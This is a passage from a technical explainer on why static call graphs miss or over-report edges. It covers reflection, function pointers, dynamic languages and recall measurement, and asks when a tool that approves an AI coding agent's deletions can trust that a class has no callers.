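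The averages exclude runs that ran out of memory, so they do not all cover the same apps, and they count runs that reached the time limit as five hours. Some of the speed may also come from leaving out app behaviour. On Microsoft Word, FlowDroid followed 6.3 billion links between methods with CHA and fewer than 800 with each of the four context-sensitive graphs. A drop that large may mean that the smaller graphs left out most of the app. There was no way to check this, because the Play Store apps have no list of known leaks. A faster analysis is of little use to a gate that approves deletions if the speed comes from dropping real callers.

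### Function pointers in C

C has no classes, but a C program can store a function's address in a variable (a function pointer) and call whichever function it points to. This is an indirect call. *Neuro-Symbolic Indirect-Call Analysis under Opaque Pointers* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly 58,000 indirect calls in one version of the Linux kernel.

The counterpart of CHA for function pointers is to match functions by type. This method assumes that an indirect call can reach any function whose address the program takes and whose parameter and return types match the pointer's. *Where Does It Go?* (Lu and Hu, 2019) illustrates the method's weakness with two functions that copy a string. `copy_with_check` first tests whether the string fits, and `copy_no_check` does not. The program stores `copy_with_check` in a structure of type B and `copy_no_check` in one of type C, then makes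 one call through each. Because both functions have the same type, the method gives each call two targets. A bug finder that follows the false edge from the B structure to `copy_no_check` will warn of a buffer overflow that can't happen there.

Lu and Hu's multi-layer type analysis also matches the types of the structures that hold the pointer. A call through a B structure can then reach only functions that the program stores in B structures, which leaves one target for each call. It removed 86% to 98% of the targets left by plain type matching in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels and the Firefox browser. Lu and Hu reported that it introduced no new missing edges.

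Later tests have not supported that confidence. Du, Kemerlis and colleagues (2026) evaluated five multi-layer techniques and found that the implementations fell short of their designs, with many target sets missing or empty. Compiler optimisations made all five unsound. Control-flow integrity, a defence against program hijacking, uses such sets to decide which indirect calls to permit. A missing target can therefore block a legitimate call, while an extra one gives an attacker another place to send the program.

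A change in LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, has made matching harder still. Many analyses work on LLVM's intermediate code, which since version 17 no longer records what type of data a pointer refers to. *Type Deduction Analysis Reconstructing Transparent Pointer Types in LLVM IR* (2026) reports that compiler projects that need this information must now rely on outdated versions of LLVM.

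Li and colleagues show the effect on one call in the web server nginx, which reached 25 functions in their recorded runs. Type matching lists those 25 functions and 16 others. A standard pointer analysis lists none, because it cannot track the functions through the array that holds nginx's modules. Multi-layer matching, without the erased types, resolves none of the 351 indirect calls in nginx. The pattern is the same as at site 2 of the Exporter program, where the crude method includes every known target and the refined ones find none.

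Their own tool, FACET, uses debugging information to work out which field of a structure each call reads, then looks for the functions that the program stores in that field. It adds an edge to a function only if it finds evidence that the program stores the function there, and removes an edge only if it finds evidence that rules the function out. A function's absence from a list that may be incomplete does not count as evidence for removal.

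FACET then produces two graphs. The first, for uses such as control-flow integrity, keeps every edge of the initial pointer analysis and adds only those with the strongest evidence. The second, suited to bug finding, also removes edges based on stated assumptions and uses a language model to decide some of the remaining cases. Across 14 C programs, the second graph cut the average number of targets per call from 25.9 to 5.2, and recall against recorded runs rose from 0.77 to 0.98. The first graph is a better starting point for a deletion gate because it keeps every initial edge, although it can still lack callers that the initial analysis missed and FACET did not recover.

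### Python and JavaScript

CHA in Java and type matching in C both use declared types to limit the possible targets. Python and JavaScript do not require type declarations. In a Python version of the Exporter program, the variable `second` could hold any object. The nearest equivalent of CHA would link site 2 to every method named `run` in the program and its libraries, including the one in Python's standard `Thread` class. That would still protect `CsvExporter`, but it would add many more false edges.

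Python tools therefore tend to follow values through the program, as 0-CFA does. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *JARVIS*, use an example from a system monitor to show how this can produce false targets. The program stores three classes, `Proc`, `Cpu` and `Mem`, in the same variable at different times, and calls the variable's `redo` method while it holds `Cpu`. An earlier tool, PyCG, ignores the order of statements, so it lists the `redo` methods of all three classes. JARVIS processes the statements in order and replaces the old value with each new one, so it lists only the `redo` method of `Cpu`.

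Following values through a whole program also takes a lot of time and memory. Huang and colleagues ran PyCG on six Python applications together with their libraries, with a limit of 24 hours and 8 GB of memory. PyCG finished none of them, although the applications themselves had at most 5,000 lines of code. JARVIS starts from the application's own functions and analyses only the library code that they can reach.

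Context sensitivity gives a modest further gain in at least one Python tool. *CPyGraph* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark built for the tool, precision rose from 91.4% without context to 95.0% with the most precise settings, while recall stayed at 100%. These figures cover call edges and other relations between parts of a program. The benchmark consists of small test programs, so the results do not show how well the tool would handle a large application.

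JavaScript programs can store functions in variables and pass them to other functions, so even a plain call such as `f()` may have several possible targets. *Static JavaScript Call Graphs* (2024) compared five tools on 26 benchmark programs and six modules for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. Most of the tools found edges that all the others missed. Two of them combined found 99% of the real edges that any tool found, and 98% of the edges they reported were real. A gate can combine the tools' graphs and approve a deletion only if no tool reports a caller, though it would still miss any edge that all the tools miss.

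Only two of the five tools could analyse current multi-file Node.js modules. They agreed on almost 60% of the call edges, and each found valid edges that the other had missed. A gate that relied on one tool alone could approve deleting a function whose caller only the other had found.

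## Reflection and other calls the analysis cannot see

RTA and 0-CFA both miss the edge from site 2 to `CsvExporter.run` because the program creates the object by reflection rather than with a `new` expression.

### How a reflective call hides its target

Reflection in Java usually starts with a name. `Class.forName(name)` finds the class with that name and returns an object that represents it. The program can then call `newInstance()` on this object to create an instance of the class, as it does at site 2. It can also call `getMethod(methodName)` to get an object that represents one of the class's methods, and run that method with `invoke`. The names are ordinary strings, and the compiler does not check that they refer to anything, so the Exporter program still compiles after the agent deletes `CsvExporter`.

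Site 2 uses reflection only to create the object, but programs often use it to make calls as well. *Understanding and Analyzing Java Reflection* (Li, Tan and Xue, 2017) examined the reflective operations that create objects, call methods or access fields in 16 Java programs. On average, `newInstance` accounted for 46% of these operations and `invoke` for 33%.

Missing one target can leave many edges out of the graph, because a call-graph algorithm only analyses methods it has reached. If it misses the call to `CsvExporter.run`, and that method calls ten helper methods, the graph also lacks the edges to the helpers, and the gate may approve deleting them. In the programming environment Eclipse, an analysis that found 35 more reflective targets than another tool also found 25,177 more real call edges.

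### Other hidden calls

Sometimes the analysis does not have the code that will run. A Java program can download or generate classes while it runs, and a JavaScript program can build a string and run it with `eval`. According to *In Defense of Soundiness*, a practical analysis may treat `eval` as doing nothing unless it can work out the string in advance.

Other calls come from outside the code under analysis. A Java program can use native code, written in a language such as C, that calls back into Java. Frameworks also call a program's code. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Android app that calls `execute()` on a background task. Android then calls the task's `doInBackground()` method, although no line of the app calls it. In dependency injection, a framework creates the objects a class needs and passes them in.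 If a framework supplied the exporter at site 2, the program's own code might contain neither a `new` expression nor a call to `Class.forName`.

Attackers can exploit these gaps. The Android malware Scylla uses the system's job scheduler to start its harmful code under certain conditions. Samhi and colleagues tried 13 analysis tools on it, and only four could trace the calls as far as the trigger.

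The Java virtual machine, which runs compiled Java programs, also makes calls of its own. When site 2 loads `CsvExporter`, the machine runs any code that the class uses to set up its static fields. It can also run constructors when it rebuilds an object from stored data. Bodden, Sewe and colleagues (2010), in *Taming Reflection*, were surprised to find Java calling the constructor of the abstract class `AbstractSet` this way, because programs cannot normally create instances of abstract classes. They had to change their analyser to accept such calls.

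Some calls do not look like calls. In JavaScript, reading or writing a property can run a getter or setter function, which makes it hard even to identify where calls can happen, as *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (2022) notes. Sui (2021), in *An Investigation into the Unsoundness of Static Program Analysis*, includes dynamic proxies among Java's difficult features. Java generates the class of a proxy object at run time, and every call to one of the proxy's interface methods goes to a single handler method.

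### Six ways to treat site 2

The table shows the results of treating site 2 in six different ways while 0-CFA handles site 1. The log comes from a run with the current configuration file, and the annotation is correct.

| Treatment of site 2 | Targets found there | Precision | Recall | Delete `CsvExporter` (live) | Delete `XmlExporter` (dead) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | none | 1 | 1/2 | allowed (missed danger) | allowed |
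| Resolve constant names | none | 1 | 1/2 | allowed (missed danger) | allowed |
| Assume any class | every `run()` method | near 0 | 1 | refused | refused (false alarm) |
| Use the cast | all three exporters | 1/2 | 1 | refused | refused (false alarm) |
| Use a log of earlier runs | `CsvExporter.run` | 1 | 1 | refused | allowed |
| Use an annotation | `CsvExporter.run` | 1 | 1 | refused | allowed |

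An analysis that ignores reflective calls adds no false edges to the call graph, but it misses every target the program reaches only by reflection. Li, Bissyandé and colleagues report in *DroidRA* that Android analysis tools usually ignore these calls, even though malware writers use reflection to hide what their apps do.

Resolving constant names fails at site 2 because the name comes from a file. It would work if the call were `Class.forName("CsvExporter")`. In the 16 programs that Li, Tan and Xue studied, only 49% of the reflective calls that take a name used a constant. Some tools can also use part of a name, so if the program added "Exporter" to a word from the file, they could limit the targets to classes whose names end in "Exporter". Resolving names rarely over-reports, but it can find the wrong target if a program's own class loader returns a different class from the one requested.

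An analysis that allows for any class avoids that problem but produces a huge graph. If it ignores the cast, it must link site 2 to every `run()` method without parameters, much as a Python version of CHA would. It must also assume that `newInstance()` can create an instance of any class with a parameterless constructor, and the gate would then block the deletion of any such class. The analysis would still miss code it does not have, such as a plug-in installed later, so methods that only the plug-in calls would seem to have no callers.

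The cast at site 2 narrows the possibilities to the three exporters, as the declared type did for CHA. With the edge at site 1, this gives four edges, two of them real. Several Java analysis tools use this technique, but they typically look for a cast that always follows the call in the same method, and 28% of the `newInstance` calls in the 16 programs had no such cast. Casts to very general types also leave many possible targets. In one database program, a cast to `Serializable`, an interface for objects that Java can store as data, allowed 1,391 classes.

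### Learning from earlier runs

Bodden and colleagues built TamiFlex to log the location and target of each reflective call while a program runs. It also saves a copy of every class the program loads, including those from remote sources or generated at run time. An extended version of the analyser Soot then adds the logged targets to its call graph. For the Exporter program, a single run would log `CsvExporter`, and 0-CFA would have an object to follow to site 2.

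TamiFlex's developers faced almost the same problem as the gate. They wanted to analyse DaCapo, a collection of Java test programs whose launcher reads a class name from a configuration file and creates the object by reflection. For 12 of the 14 programs, they could check the resulting graph against a separate recording of all calls. An early comparison exposed an edge they had forgotten to add, but in the end the graph contained every recorded call. Logging usually slowed the programs by less than 10%.

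The guarantee covers only the recorded runs. One test program, the document formatter fop, produces a PDF file from its small test input and a PostScript file from its default input, and the two runs call substantially different methods. A gate with a log from only the PDF run could approve deleting the PostScript code. Runs on the same input can also differ, and three multithreaded programs needed more than one run before the log stopped growing.

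By default, Soot ignores any reflective call that has no entry in the log. It can instead insert code that stops the program or prints a warning if a later run reaches such a call. A gate should treat calls missing from the log as "unknown". Old log entries can also make a gate refuse too much, because they remain after the program has changed. If the configuration file once named `XmlExporter`, an old entry could keep that class protected long after anyone needed it.

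### Asking the programmer

An annotation at site 2 doesn't require running the program, but it can go out of date. If someone edits the configuration file to name `XmlExporter` without updating the annotation, the gate will protect the wrong class. The gate will also block harmless deletions if the annotation lists classes that the program no longer loads.

An annotation can also be true only for a particular test. For xalan, a program that transforms documents, Li, Tan and Xue marked two groups of reflective operations as never executed because the supplied test file did not trigger them. That was enough for the experiment, but a gate would need the annotations to be true for every file users might supply.

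Software can do some of this work when a configuration file has a known format. Li, Tan and Xue mention a 2011 framework for web applications that derives descriptions of reflective behaviour from the code and its configuration files. A similar tool for the Exporter program could read `CsvExporter` from the file and update the call graph whenever the file changed. It would need the file the company deploys, which may differ from the copy stored with the code.

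### Inferring targets from how the program uses them

Even when the full name is unknown, the code around a reflective call often limits what the call can do. Useful clues include the number and types of the arguments, the object the program calls the method on, any cast applied to the result, and any known part of the name. Li, Tan and Xue call this the self-inferencing property of reflective code.

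In Eclipse, for example, a method adds an underscore to a command that the user types and calls the method with the resulting name. The analysis can't determine the command, but it can determine that the program always passes a single argument of the class `FrameworkCommandInterpreter`. The target must therefore have exactly one parameter, and that parameter must accept this class, which rules out most other methods.

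Their tool, SOLAR, combines such clues with an analysis that follows objects. When it can't determine which class `newInstance()` will use, it creates a placeholder and follows it through the program. When the placeholder reaches a cast, SOLAR replaces it with one object for each class that the cast allows. At site 2 this gives the same three exporters as before, but SOLAR would still find them if the cast were in a different method.

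SOLAR also checks whether its clues are strong enough to cover every possible target. For a call `m.invoke(y, args)`, at least one of these conditions must hold:

- SOLAR knows the class of every object that `y` can refer to;
- SOLAR knows the name of the method and the possible types of the arguments.

If neither holds, SOLAR lists the call as unsoundly resolved. It also reports where the program looked up the class and the method, because a programmer is more likely to find the missing information there.

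Li, Tan and Xue prove that if every reflective call in a program passes such checks, SOLAR's result is sound for a core part of Java that excludes native code. The proof makes four assumptions. The analysis must have every class that the program can load, class loaders must return the class requested, casts must never fail, and every object created by reflection must later reach a cast or another reflective operation. An object that does all its work in its constructor could break the last assumption.

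SOLAR analysed seven of 11 large Java programs within three hours without help and listed no unsound calls. Three more took too long at first, so Li, Tan and Xue ran a lighter version, which listed 13 calls as unsoundly resolved. Inspection confirmed all 13. After seven annotations, SOLAR could finish those three programs. The usual method of annotating names that are not constants would have needed 338. SOLAR still could not finish the 11th program, a Python interpreter.

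In the ten programs that SOLAR could analyse, it found all 570 targets that the recorded runs created or called by reflection. Two earlier tools found 196 and 230 of them. SOLAR was about as precise as those tools on a standard measure, but took two to three times as long on average. The test was somewhat favourable, because the researchers used recorded runs to help collect the classes they gave SOLAR. In practice, a gate might not have all those classes.

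A gate can use the list of unresolved calls to identify where "no callers" may mean "unknown". The uncertainty can spread to other calls, however, because a method that the analysis misses may create objects that they use. To be strictly safe, the gate should rely on a missing edge only if the list is empty or the gate can show that the unresolved calls do not affect that edge.

Handling reflection well may also help little when most of a program's hidden calls come from elsewhere. Samhi and colleagues tested static analysis tools on 1,000 Android apps and found that the tools missed an average of 61% of the methods that ran. They found that even a tool designed to resolve reflection brought no significant improvement, and they attribute many of the omissions to calls from Android and other frameworks, which the tools did not model properly.

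### Running parts of the program

A log covers only the code that earlier runs reached. *Reducing Static Analysis Unsoundness with Approximate Interpretation* (Laursen, Xu and Møller, 2024) describes a way to partly avoid this limit for JavaScript by running pieces of a program separately.

Their main target is the dynamic property access, in which a program computes the name of the property it reads or writes. Express, a library for web servers, uses this in a loop that goes through a list of request types such as "get" and "post" and adds a function to an object under each name. An application can then call `app.get(...)`, even though no line of code defines a function called `get`. An analysis that ignores the loop misses this call. One that assumes the loop can write to any property can't distinguish Express's functions from each other, and its result may be too large to use.

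Approximate interpretation first runs the main code of each module, then tries to run each function it has discovered but not yet run. It supplies a placeholder for any unknown argument. Calling the placeholder does nothing and returns the placeholder again, so execution can continue. Approximate interpretation runs strings passed to `eval` as code. To reduce the risk of harm, it replaces the functions that access files or the network with substitutes. It also limits loops and nested calls to stop runs that go on too long.

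During these runs, the tool records which function the program stored in which property of which object. The static analysis adds these facts to its own. Recording each object, property name and function together makes the analysis more precise. Suppose a line stores a different function under a different property name in each of three objects. If the tool recorded the objects, names and functions separately, the analysis would have to allow all 27 combinations instead of the three real ones.

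On 141 JavaScript programs, the method added 55.1% more call edges on average, and the extra runs took an average of 4.5 seconds per program. For 36 projects, Laursen and colleagues could compare the results with calls recorded during the projects' own tests. Average recall rose from 75.9% to 88.1%, while precision fell by 1.5%. The added edges also showed that the projects could reach 55 known vulnerable functions in their libraries, up from 52. A gate that used the original graph could have dismissed the three extra functions as unreachable.

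The gains varied widely. Recall rose from 40.1% to 98.0% for the web library connect but stayed at 70.6% for typedi, a dependency-injection library. The method reached only 60% of functions overall, and it still missed whole modules when a program computed their names. It can also add false edges, because a function may behave differently with a placeholder than in a real run. For one library, precision fell from 92.6% to 80.3%, while recall nearly doubled.

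Approximate interpretation would probably not find the edge at site 2 in a JavaScript version of the Exporter program. It replaces the function that reads the file with a substitute, so the program would receive a placeholder instead of the name `CsvExporter`. The method works best when the program computes the name from its own code, as Express does. TamiFlex can recover a name from a file because it records real runs.

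### Refusing reflection altogether

A gate could refuse to judge any program that contains reflection or similar features. This would avoid many missed edges, but the gate could then judge few programs. *In Defense of Soundiness* says that assuming programs don't use these features excludes most programs. When Li, Tan and Xue chose programs from an older version of DaCapo for their study, they excluded only one for having no reflection in its own code. Even that program depends on Java's standard library, which uses reflection heavily.

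Another option is to require programmers to write code without reflection. Site 2 could create its exporter like this:

```java
Exporter second = switch (name) {
    case "PdfExporter" -> new PdfExporter();
    case "CsvExporter" -> new CsvExporter();
    case "XmlExporter" -> new XmlExporter();
    default -> throw new IllegalArgumentException(name);
};
```

0-CFA would now find all three exporters at site 2 without any special treatment. The call graph would be no more precise than with the cast, and the gate would still block the deletion of `XmlExporter`. But if the gate allowed the deletion of `CsvExporter`, the program would no longer compile, so the mistake would appear before anyone ran the program.

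The drawback is that programmers would have to edit and recompile this code for every new exporter, and customers could not add their own as plug-ins. Bodden and colleagues suspect that DaCapo's designers used reflection so that they could add test programs without recompiling the launcher. In 2006, the researchers replaced the launcher's reflective calls with direct ones. They later discovered that the test programs also used reflection, so the call graphs were still missing many edges.

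## Measuring and marking what the call graph misses

Rewriting site 2 as a `switch` would fix one missing edge, but an engineer would still not know how many others are missing. The most direct way to find out is to run the program, record its calls and check whether the static graph contains them.

### Comparing the graph with recorded runs

The dynamic call graph, D, holds every edge that the recorded runs produced. S is still the static graph and G the real one. Any edge in D but not in S is a certain miss, like the edge at site 2 that one run of the Exporter program exposes. When S has an edge that D lacks, we can't tell whether S is wrong, because the edge may still be in G.

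Measured recall, |S ∩ D| / |D|, is the share of recorded edges that S contains, and measured precision is |S ∩ D| / |S|. Helm and colleagues prove that measured precision never exceeds true precision, and that adding runs never lowers it. Measured recall can be too high or too low, because the analysis may do better or worse on the calls that the runs left out. It still limits what the true recall can be. Write r for measured recall and c for coverage, |D| / |G|, the share of real edges that the runs recorded. Then

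r × c ≤ true recall ≤ 1 − (1 − r) × c.

Suppose G has 100 edges, the runs recorded 60 of them, and S contains 54 of those 60. Measured recall is 0.9 and coverage, c, is 0.6. S lacks the other six recorded edges, but it might contain anywhere from none to all of the 40 unrecorded ones, so its true recall is between 0.54 and 0.94. The difference between these bounds is always 1 − c, so only better coverage can narrow it.

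Nobody can calculate c exactly, since that would require G. Helm and colleagues use ordinary code coverage as a guide, but coverage also counts code that can never run from the chosen entry point. Their runs of the SVG library Batik covered only 27% of its branches, partly because Batik includes an SVG browser whose 217 classes cannot run when the program starts as an image converter.

Agreement between the static and recorded graphs can be better evidence. For Jasml, a small program that processes compiled Java code, eight static graphs each contained at least 99.5% of the program's own methods that ran, and about 96% of the methods in those graphs ran. A static graph should err by including methods that can't run, and a recording by missing some that can, so both were probably close to the true set of methods that can run.

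### Choosing what to run

Unit tests are a convenient source of runs, but they can distort the result. A test that calls `XmlExporter.run` directly puts an edge in D that is not in G, so even a perfect static analysis from `main` would appear to miss an edge. The bounds would fail too, because they depend on every edge in D also being in G. Helm and colleagues warn that recordings of tests can make both recall and precision arbitrarily wrong.

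They instead start the recorded runs and the static analysis from the same entry point and vary only the input. For the SQL database Axion, they collected commands from the test suites of three other databases. They then looked for reachable code that had not run and wrote inputs to trigger it, such as `LIST SYSTEM TABLES`, which is not a standard SQL command. Finally, they used a fuzzer, a program that randomly changes inputs and keeps the changed inputs that reach new code.

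Branch coverage for Axion was 45% with the collected commands, 51% with the handwritten additions and 58% after fuzzing. Without examples to start from, the fuzzer reached only 26% on Axion and 1% on Batik. Someone measuring the analysis behind a gate should therefore start with real inputs and extend them with a fuzzer.

### Small test programs

It is much less work to write small programs whose call graphs are obvious and check which edges a tool finds. Reif, Kübler and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Unsoundness of Call Graph Construction Algorithms for Java*, designed a suite of such tests to produce a "fingerprint" of each algorithm. WALA handled reflection and the new features of Java 8 better than Soot, though both missed some expected edges.

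The same group's toolchain, *Judge* (2019), extends the comparison to Doop and OPAL. The frameworks differed so much in their support for difficult features that the group called it "bogus" to compare call graphs from two different frameworks, even if both used RTA.

These suites are good at showing which features a tool supports, but they can't show how often real programs depend on the unsupported ones. Helm and colleagues cite the Python tool PyCG, which passed 103 of 112 small tests (92%) but had a recall of only 70% on five real applications, measured against call graphs its developers had worked out by hand.

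Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026), in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph*, found an even larger gap. They compared the causes of missing edges in the Judge suite's 112 small programs with those in real Java applications, and only 2.9% of the real misses had a cause found in the suite. Most of the others came from interactions between an application, its libraries and its frameworks, which a program written to test a single feature does not have. A high score on small tests is therefore weak evidence that a gate can rely on the absence of an edge.

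### Recall on real Java programs

In *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020), Sui and three colleagues tested the framework Doop on 31 real Java programs. They recorded the programs running their own tests and a set of generated tests. According to Sui's thesis, the recording and the static analysis used the same single generated entry point for each program, and recall was the share of executed methods that appeared anywhere in the static graph.

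Doop's median recall was 0.884, so for half the programs it missed more than 11% of the methods that ran. With support for reflection and other dynamic features, the median was 0.935, but only 20 of the 31 programs finished within the six-hour limit, so part of the improvement may come from which programs finished.

Median recall also depended on the choice of tests. It was 0.859 against the developers' tests and 0.904 against the generated ones. Sui's likely explanation is that generated tests use dynamic features less, so measuring recall only with generated tests may overstate it.

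Reflective calls through `Method.invoke` could explain only about 8% of the misses. Calls that the Java virtual machine makes itself, with no matching call in the program, could explain 52%, and objects that come from native code could explain 40%. A miss can have several possible causes. Even printing a line of text involves a method that Doop could not reach, because Java uses several layers of reflection to create the object that encodes the text.

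Only about a fifth of the missed methods belonged to the applications or their third-party libraries. The rest were in Java's standard library, which an agent cleaning up an application would not ask to delete. In a sample of application methods that the virtual machine called directly, 86% were static initialisers, which set up a class's static fields. A gate can protect these without a better call graph by keeping a class's initialiser as long as anything uses the class.

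### Recall on Android apps

Recall was far lower on Android, where Samhi and colleagues found that tools missed an average of 61% of the methods that ran. To record those methods, they added logging code to their 1,000 apps and sent each one random taps and other input for five minutes. They ran 13 tools in 25 configurations, allowing each configuration an hour per app. The comparison between tools uses only the 126 apps that every tool finished analyzing. Those apps were probably among the simplest, so the tools may do worse on the others.

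Much of the problem lay in the entry points, the methods that Android or another framework starts directly. They made up about a sixth of the methods in the recordings and 20% of the missed methods. The other 80% were methods that the app reaches from entry points. One tool, SootFX, treated only threads as entry points and missed nearly everything.

The runs reached 8% of each app's methods on average. Samhi and colleagues argue that this low coverage makes their finding conservative. The number of missed methods is conservative, since more runs can only raise it, but the percentage could move either way. The recall bounds apply to methods as well as edges, so a measured recall of 0.39 with a coverage of 0.08 would allow a true recall anywhere from 0.03 to 0.95. The real range is narrower, because apps contain library code that they never use, so the runs covered more than 8% of the methods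 that can run. But the 61% miss rate is still best read as describing the code that a few minutes of random use reaches.

Recordings can also help repair the graph. In *Do you have 5 min?*, Samhi, Miltenberger and colleagues (2025) gave FlowDroid, the Android taint analysis tool, the entry points recorded in five-minute runs of 78 apps. The static analysis continues from each new entry point into code that never ran, whereas a log of reflective calls adds only targets that the program has already used. The average graph grew from 50,626 methods to 65,534, and FlowDroid reported 152 data flows instead of 105. The researchers checked ten of the new flows by hand, and all were real.

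### Does a more precise graph miss more?

Sui's and Samhi's groups seem to disagree about whether greater precision lowers recall. Sui's group found that making the analysis more precise hardly changed recall, with a median of 0.884 without context sensitivity and 0.880 with it. Samhi's group found that more precise algorithms missed more methods. FlowDroid missed an average of 1,294 executed methods per app with CHA, 1,499 with RTA, 1,621 with VTA and 1,965 with SPARK.

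Sui added calling contexts to an analysis that already followed objects, and both versions miss calls on any object the analysis never found. Samhi and colleagues instead moved from CHA, which needs only declared types, to SPARK, which follows objects and so loses calls like the one at site 2.

Helm and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. The table shows results for the framework OPAL, counting call edges and including Java's standard library.

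| Program | CHA: recall | CHA: measured precision | 0-CFA: recall | 0-CFA: measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axion (SQL database) | 92.2% | 0.4% | 60.7% | 19.4% |
| Batik (SVG library) | 93.1% | 0.9% | 58.2% | 21.6% |
| Jasml (compiled Java code) | 95.1% | 0.2% | 64.4% | 11.6% |
| Xerces (XML library) | 93.5% | 0.7% | 33.8% | 21.0% |

These are ordinary Java programs, so the loss of recall is not limited to Android. Both findings can be right, because replacing declared types with object tracking can lower recall a lot, while adding context to object tracking lowers it only a little more. Faulty implementations may also contribute, and Samhi and colleagues could not tell how much of the loss came from the algorithms themselves.

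They conclude that researchers should stop working on precision until call graphs miss less. That priority suits a gate that approves deletions, but the gate still needs some precision. More than 99% of the edges in the table's CHA graphs never appeared in a run, and many of them would probably block harmless deletions.

Recall also depends on whether a study counts methods or edges. Doop's 0-CFA graph of Batik contained 65% of the methods that ran but only 30% of the edges, because a method counts as found if the graph reaches it by any route. Method recall is more relevant to a deletion gate, which mainly depends on whether a method has any caller. Edge recall is better suited to a rule about where secret data can flow, because such a rule depends on particular edges.

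### Tracing a miss to its cause

Average recall doesn't show whether the missing edges matter to the class the gate is checking. Call-graph tools usually don't flag the calls they fail to resolve. Rafieian and colleagues built CGRizz, which adds such flags to existing tools, and applied it to WALA, OPAL and Soot.

CGRizz first compares D and S. It keeps only the missing edges whose caller is in both graphs, where the analysis reached the caller but missed the call. An AI agent then reads the program and the tool's source code and proposes a cause, which pairs a pattern in the program with the place in the tool that fails to handle it. One example is almost identical to site 2. The program passes a variable to `Class.forName`, but OPAL's code handles only constant strings there.

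The proposal may be wrong, so CGRizz accepts it only if three checks succeed:

1. An agent writes code that detects the pattern as a program runs. In the original program, this detector must connect the pattern to the missing edge.
2. An agent writes a small test program. The detector must find the pattern there too, and the tool must miss the edge that the detector predicts.
3. An agent inserts a warning into the tool at the suspected place. When the tool analyses the test program, the warning must appear wherever the pattern does.

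If a check fails, the agents receive an explanation and try again, up to a fixed limit. In one case, WALA had missed a call on a list inside a plug-in object. The agent attributed the miss to reflection, because the program created the plug-in reflectively, but the detector could not confirm that cause. WALA actually missed the call because the program had stored data about the plug-in in a map, and WALA's 0-CFA did not model how values get into and out of maps.

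CGRizz encountered 1,459 missing edges. Agents investigated 151 of them individually, taking about half an hour per edge, and Rafieian and colleagues confirmed all 151 causes by hand. CGRizz matched another 1,227 edges to those causes by running the detectors on the other programs. In a sample of 100 matches, 86 were correct. The remaining 81 edges failed a check or had no working test or detector.

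The causes were specific enough for the tools' developers to act on. Soot's maintainers confirmed four of the five reports they received and fixed three. WALA's maintainers confirmed two and said that a third omission was a deliberate trade-off, which they agreed to document better.

### How well the warnings carry over

After this training, the modified tools can warn about programs that nobody has run. Rafieian and colleagues repeatedly set aside a fifth of their programs and checked whether causes found in the rest would account for the missing edges in that fifth. On average, the warnings covered 74% of the missing edges for WALA, 82% for Soot and 92% for OPAL. WALA's figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

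This test was indirect because it counted an edge as covered if CGRizz had matched it to a cause from the training programs. Rafieian and colleagues also ran the modified tools on eight new programs, where the warnings identified 5 of 6 causes for WALA, 9 of 12 for Soot and 9 of 11 for OPAL.

Both tests leave out calls from inside Java's library and calls that the virtual machine makes itself. The virtual machine's calls were the most common cause of misses in Sui's study, so these figures overstate the share of all missing edges that the warnings cover.

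It is also not known how many warnings are false. Rafieian and colleagues do not report precision, because a warning may point to a real missed call that the recordings did not capture, and labelling unseen edges as false is known to produce many errors. They did find that some warnings were too broad. For example, a warning about native code could appear whenever the tool had no object for a call, even if native code was not the reason.

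### How a gate can use the warnings

The warnings let a gate distinguish "no caller found" from "no caller found, but the analysis could not resolve a call here". Suppose the gate uses a 0-CFA graph of the Exporter program, and the tool warns that the class name at site 2 is not constant. Suppose the program also contains an unused class, `DateHelper`, which does not implement `Exporter`.

| Request | Callers in the graph | Warning that could involve the class | Answer |
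|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `PdfExporter` | site 1 | site 2 | refuse |
| Delete `CsvExporter` | none | site 2 | unknown |
| Delete `XmlExporter` | none | site 2 | unknown |
| Delete `DateHelper` | none | none | approve |

The gate can rule out `DateHelper` because of the cast at site 2, provided the cast never fails.

Methods that a hidden target calls can look dead too. The gate can handle this by adding provisional edges from each warning to all its possible targets and rebuilding the graph. Any method reachable only through a provisional edge is "unknown".

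A log of earlier runs would let the gate refuse to delete `CsvExporter` outright, but `XmlExporter` stays "unknown" however many runs leave it out.

An approval is still not a guarantee, because the warnings do not cover every missing edge. If the graph lacked 12 of every 100 real edges and the warnings covered 80% of those, two or three would be missing without a warning. These rates also come from ordinary software, and the recall measured there may not hold for code written by someone with a reason to avoid detection.

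### Rewriting the code that causes the warning

Programmers can also remove the cause of a warning. Rafieian and colleagues gave CGRizz's reports on 47 missing edges in real applications to a coding agent and asked it to rewrite the code without changing what the program does. A separate agent wrote tests for the changed parts. In 30 of the 47 cases, the new code passed the tests and the edge was no longer missing.

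Some of the changes were small. One program used reflection to read a field in another class, and the agent recovered four missing edges by replacing this with an ordinary call to `getCache`. In another program, a single change to how it created a network connection recovered 31 missing edges. The agent could not fix the other 17 cases, either because the program needed a library feature with no safe replacement or because the call depended on information that exists only at run time.

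A rewrite that passes the tests can still become incorrect later. One program looped over all its message types by calling `EnumSet.allOf`, which OPAL does not model. The agent replaced the call with an array that names each type. OPAL could then find the missing edges, but if a programmer later adds a message type and forgets to add it to the array, the program will skip it.

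## Using inferred edges and confidence scores

When the code does not determine which method a call will run, a tool can leave the edge out, as 0-CFA does at site 2, or add an inferred edge, which is a guess based on a heuristic, a type constraint or a trained model. Many tools also give each edge a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a gate could ignore edges that score below some cut-off. Whether that is safe depends on what the score measures.

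### Code graphs for AI coding agents

Inferred edges have become common because AI coding agents need to navigate large programs. An agent can search and read the files, but this uses many tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. It can instead query a code graph, a database of the program's functions and classes and the links between them. *Codebase-Memory* (Vogel, Meyer-Eschenbach and colleagues, 2026) tested a code graph on 31 repositories. An agent using the graph reached 83% answer quality with a tenth of the tokens used by an agent that explored the files, which reached 92%.

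*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes another such tool, CodeGraph, which has commands that list a function's callers and everything that depends on it. An agent about to delete `CsvExporter` would probably run these commands first.

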